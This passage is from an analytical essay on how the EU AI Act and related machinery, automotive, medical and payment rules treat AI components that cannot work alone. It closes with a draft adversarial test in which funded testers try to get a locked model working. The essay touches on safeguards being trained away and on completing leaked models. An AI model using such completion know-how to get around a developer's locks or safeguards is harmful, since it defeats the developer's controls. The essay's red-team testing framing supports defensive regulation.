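A developer also can't escape the AI Act by making its system depend on people. The Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", according to the unofficial consolidated text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as a separate element of the definition, but require only some independence from human involvement. A planner that drafts a payment plan by itself meets this requirement, even if a person supplies every invoice and approves every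 payment.

Half a model is harder to classify. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* notes that the Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model in general. A general-purpose model must perform a wide range of tasks competently, which neither Alice's half nor Bob's can do alone. But the definition also applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a regulator could reasonably treat two halves that are meant to work together as one model. The Act has no rule for split models and doesn't specify which partner would be the provider.

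### When the component goes into a product

The Act's strictest duties for permitted AI apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, and an outside body must assess the product. AI that is itself such a product also qualifies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's example is a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close. AI that times a lift's doors also qualifies, even if its maker only wanted an efficient lift, because a malfunction could injure someone. AI that recommends music in a toy is not a safety component.

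The payment planner would almost certainly fall outside this category, because the Commission lists AI for billing controls among functions that aren't in themselves safety functions. The lift doors are a better example of how the Act divides responsibility.

Suppose a software company makes the door controller and a lift manufacturer sells it inside lifts under its own name. Under Article 25(3), the lift manufacturer then counts as the provider and has all of a provider's duties. According to Recital 87, the manufacturer has to make sure the embedded AI complies. Article 25(4) requires the software company to agree in writing with the manufacturer on what information, technical access and other help it will give. The amended text lists AI models alongside tools, services and components, so a company that supplies only a model needs such an agreement too.

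Responsibility can also pass to the customer after a sale. A customer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider then has to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the customer targeted access for testing.

None of these duties applies yet. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

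### Incomplete machines and AI that only assists

Machinery law has a category that sounds much closer to a dependent component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines partly completed machinery as an assembly that can't perform a specific application by itself and is meant only to be incorporated into other machinery. A typical example is a robot arm with no gripper and no assigned task. Its maker supplies a declaration of incorporation instead of the usual declaration of conformity. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, one annex covers the assembly instructions. EUROGIP and ETUI's *Machinery from the Directive to the new Regulation* (2023) lists separate articles on distributors of incomplete machines. Whoever builds the finished machine is responsible for its safety.

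The resemblance stops there, because the law is meant to help the buyer complete the machine. It requires the maker to explain how, and even a thief who steals the robot arm can buy a gripper for it from a catalogue. The designer of a split or locked model, by contrast, tries to make unauthorised completion as difficult as possible.

The July amendments also removed machinery from the main part of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

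Suppliers make many car parts without knowing which car they will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier of a braking chip writes down what it assumes about the rest of the car, for instance that another part will cut the power within ten milliseconds if the chip reports a fault, and designs the chip on that basis. The carmaker must then check that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle. Until it does, the chip has not been shown to be safe in that car, even if it works on a workbench. The same method would suit dependent AI components. The maker of a locked planner could state as an assumption that no customer can unlock it for less than a certain sum, and someone would have to check that this is true.

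Medical regulators authorise some AI only as an assistant. The US rule on medical image analysers, 21 CFR 892.2070, covers software that directs a clinician's attention to possible abnormalities in a scan but isn't intended to replace a qualified radiologist's review. The manufacturer has to show that clinicians read the images better with the software's help. But the software finds the abnormalities by itself. A hospital that acted on the software's marks without a radiologist would break the conditions of use, and the rule doesn't require the manufacturer to make that impossible.

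The AI Act comes closest to this with remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Police who identify people in real time also need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without it if they apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused they must stop at once and delete the results. The law therefore requires a human decision, but the system can find matches without one. The provider may build oversight into the system or leave it to the user's procedures.

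| Rule | What is missing | Who supplies it | What stops standalone use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model, AI Act | An interface or other components | Whoever builds the system | Nothing |
| Partly completed machinery | A specific application | The maker of the finished machine | A physical gap, which the instructions explain how to close |
| Safety element out of context | Proof that the assumptions hold | The carmaker | Nothing |
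| Medical image analyser, US | A radiologist's review | The hospital | The conditions of use |
| Remote biometric identification, AI Act | Confirmation by two people | The organisation that uses it | The law, and a technical lock if the provider builds one |

### Selling a component to avoid the duties

If the law puts most of the responsibility on whoever completes a system, a company might try to avoid that responsibility by selling an unfinished one. But the maker of the door controller can't avoid the high-risk category by selling the AI separately from its product, because Article 6(1) applies either way.

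The maker could also describe the controller as a convenience. This might work, because the provider determines the intended purpose and the amended Act excludes AI that solely serves convenience, efficiency or similar ends. But another paragraph reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a door controller that could crush somebody's hand if it failed remains a safety component however the maker describes it.

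Giving the AI a minor role is more likely to keep a system out of the high-risk category. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already done, or prepare material for an assessment. Software that decides which job applicants get an interview is high-risk, while software that only puts their CVs into the same format probably isn't. The maker has to document why the exemption applies and register the system, and any system that profiles people stays high-risk. The exemption makes some sense, since a system that only prepares material has less influence on the outcome, but an employer might accept that material without checking it.

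If the original provider's terms clearly specify that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, the provider doesn't have to give documentation or help to a customer who does so anyway. That customer becomes the system's provider and has to manage without them. Free and open-source tools and components are also exempt from the requirement for a written agreement, unless they are general-purpose models.

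The law has some force against suppliers who refuse to cooperate. The July amendments made breaches of the duties to help new providers and to sign supply agreements punishable by fines, which run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies. But Article 25(5) protects trade secrets when a new provider asks for help, so the supplier of a locked model could probably withhold the key.

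A maker's duties therefore depend on its component's purpose and on who sells it, not on how hard the component is to run alone. A company that builds an expensive lock to stop its component from running alone gets no relief from these duties that a competitor couldn't get with well-written instructions.

### Whether any law requires inability

No jurisdiction appears to require that a general-purpose AI component be technically unable to work alone. The AI Act contains no such requirement, and neither do the rules on machinery, cars and medical software described above. It is hard to be certain, because such a rule could be in a law on weapons or banking that never mentions AI.

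EU payment law has a similar rule for actions. Banks generally have to demand two independent forms of proof before an electronic payment, such as a password and a phone. For payments over the internet, the proof also has to be tied to the amount and the recipient. The law therefore requires a technical part that an AI system may lack, but it places this duty on the bank, not the AI developer. It also doesn't guarantee that a human makes the decision, since companies can use automated payment processes with equivalent security.

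Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also set a technical standard for safeguards in one narrow area. A provider may not market a system that produces intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if this result is foreseeable and reproducible without "significant technical modification". The ban doesn't apply if the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The wording implies a limit on how much effort the safeguards must withstand, as a completion test would, but gives no figure. The European Union accepts refusal training and content filters as possible safeguards. It also says the ban shouldn't prevent providers from developing the underlying ability, so a model that could make such images but reliably refuses can comply.

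Other parts of the Act favour components that are easy to replace. The provider of a high-risk system must cover security of supply in its quality management, and the Act lists backups as one way to make systems robust. A design with a single key holder would have to address both. The Act also requires EU countries to keep a provider's documentation available to the authorities after a bankruptcy, but it has no similar rule for a missing key.

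### Licence terms and tiered access

A developer can use a licence to forbid standalone use without waiting for legislation. The licence of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, prohibits fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, and anyone who redistributes the model must include the same prohibition. In effect, the licence requires a person to be involved in those decisions, but the model works the same without one.

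To enforce such a licence term, the developer has to learn of the breach, identify who is responsible and find a court that will act. The term may be enough to restrain a large company with a legal department and a reputation to protect. It does little to stop an anonymous user, or a thief who never agreed to the licence.

Tiered access relies less on users keeping their promises. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators sort AI systems into three tiers according to who may obtain them:

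- Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited models. Anyone may use them anonymously and download the parameters.
- Tier 2, for research and development, requires users to identify themselves as the models become more capable. Weaker models may still come with open weights and a restrictive licence.
- Tier 3 contains the most capable systems. Approved organisations reach them through a controlled interface that records their use, and the operator can withdraw access.

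The system gets the highest tier that any of four measures indicates:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

The measures are capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of mistakes in the system's field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). If the payment planner scores 2 on capability and no more than 2 on the other measures while an officer approves each plan, it belongs in tier 2. If the company gives it the bank credentials and lets it run for weeks, its greater autonomy could raise it to tier 3. Like the Future of Life Institute's tiers, the scheme would reward role separation. A misleading label wouldn't help, because a declared purpose can raise a system's tier but can't lower it below the tier its abilities require.

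The planner's low autonomy score is valid only while the planner stays on somebody's server or behind a real barrier. If the developer publishes the planner's file, the regulator should score the agent that somebody could make by adding tools to the planner.

Tier 3 creates stronger dependence than any locked file, since the customer has no part of the model. It also brings back the reliance on a single supplier that made the Fable 5 suspension so disruptive. The paper acknowledges that restricting access concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish theirs regardless. It proposes that national AI safety institutes and an international standards body set the criteria. The body would be modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical protocols. But the Task Force's standards are voluntary, and they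 spread because a device that ignores them can't easily communicate with others. A developer who ignores an access tier faces no such obstacle.

The proposal is a framework without experiments or numerical thresholds. Its most useful idea for dependent components is that regulators would require safety evidence to address whether a model's safeguards survive an attempt to train them away. They could also ask whether training can supply a component's missing part.

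### A draft requirement for the planner

A technical requirement would have to turn "unable to work alone" into something a tester can fail. Suppose the payment company's software supplier wants to sell a locked planner and claim that a leaked copy is useless. With the key, the planner produces an acceptable plan for 92% of test batches. A ten-line program that pays whichever invoice is due first manages 40%. The numbers are invented, but a requirement could look like this:

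1. Task. The tester prepares 1,000 batches of invoices that the supplier has never seen. A plan is acceptable if it stays within the account balance, flags every forged invoice and costs at most 1% more than the cheapest possible plan.
2. Performance ceiling. Without the key, the planner may produce acceptable plans for no more than 45% of the batches.
3. Completion budget. The testers then have $2 million and three months to get the planner working. They may read the full design, download any public model and use 10,000 answers from the unlocked planner. At the end it may not exceed 60%.
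4. Independent tester. A regulator chooses the testers and pays them from a fee that every supplier owes in advance. They earn a bonus if they break the 60% limit.
5. Retesting. The certificate lasts a year. It ends sooner if somebody publishes a cheaper way to complete such models.

The first clause has to cover the right tasks and require a large enough sample. A planner that can't plan might still sort stolen invoices by supplier, as the early layers of a split model might. If that matters, the requirement has to include sorting as a separate task. With 1,000 batches and a true rate near 45%, the measured score can easily be off by three percentage points in either direction, so a planner that scores 44% has passed only narrowly.

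The budget represents a particular adversary, here a criminal group rather than a government. The testers get the full design, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. They also get answers from the unlocked planner, because a former customer would have plenty of them.

The requirement should also include a comparison that published experiments often lack. A second team gets the same money, time, public models and recorded answers, but no copy of the planner. The difference between the two teams' results shows how much the leaked planner helps.

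| Score with the locked planner | Score without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 55% | Passes, and the file gives a thief little advantage |
| 75% | 55% | Fails, because the file gives a thief a large head start |
| 75% | 74% | Fails, but a better lock would hardly help |

In the last case, the regulator should drop the requirement, because it would burden customers without keeping the ability from anyone with $2 million. This is the most likely result for ordinary payment planning, so the test makes more sense for a model with a rare and dangerous ability.

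Retesting is necessary because completion gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, if the testers spend their whole budget on computation, $2 million will buy as much progress in two years as $16 million does today. A supplier who wants a two-year certificate could let the testers spend $16 million now. But the halving time is uncertain, and the right sum could be anywhere from about $7 million to $56 million, so a yearly test with a $2 million budget is probably more sensible.

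Existing law isn't well suited to enforcing this rule. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk design first sold before the new duties apply stays exempt until it changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. A substantial modification also triggers new responsibilities. These rules make sense for a lift, which will be about as safe next year as it is today if nobody alters it. But a locked planner becomes less safe even when its file stays the same, so a retesting rule would have to take account of changes in the outside world. Article 72 already requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, and guidance under that article could ask them to track the cost of completion.

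An assessment body would also have to be qualified to run the test. The July amendments introduced codes that specify which kinds of AI a body is competent to examine. One code covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI, but none covers deliberately incomplete components, though the Commission can add codes. Writing the standard would take longer than adding a code, since late standards have already delayed the rest of the high-risk rules.

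A pass would show only that these testers failed with this budget, so it would have the same limits as the 2018 measurements. A cheap method could appear a month after certification, and the regulator would then have to withdraw the certificate.

Withdrawing a certificate does not affect copies that customers already have. The AI Act requires the provider of a faulty high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, which is close to impossible for an ordinary model that people have downloaded. A supplier whose component needs a fresh key for every session could comply by issuing no more keys, which would disable every copy except those that someone had already made to work without one.
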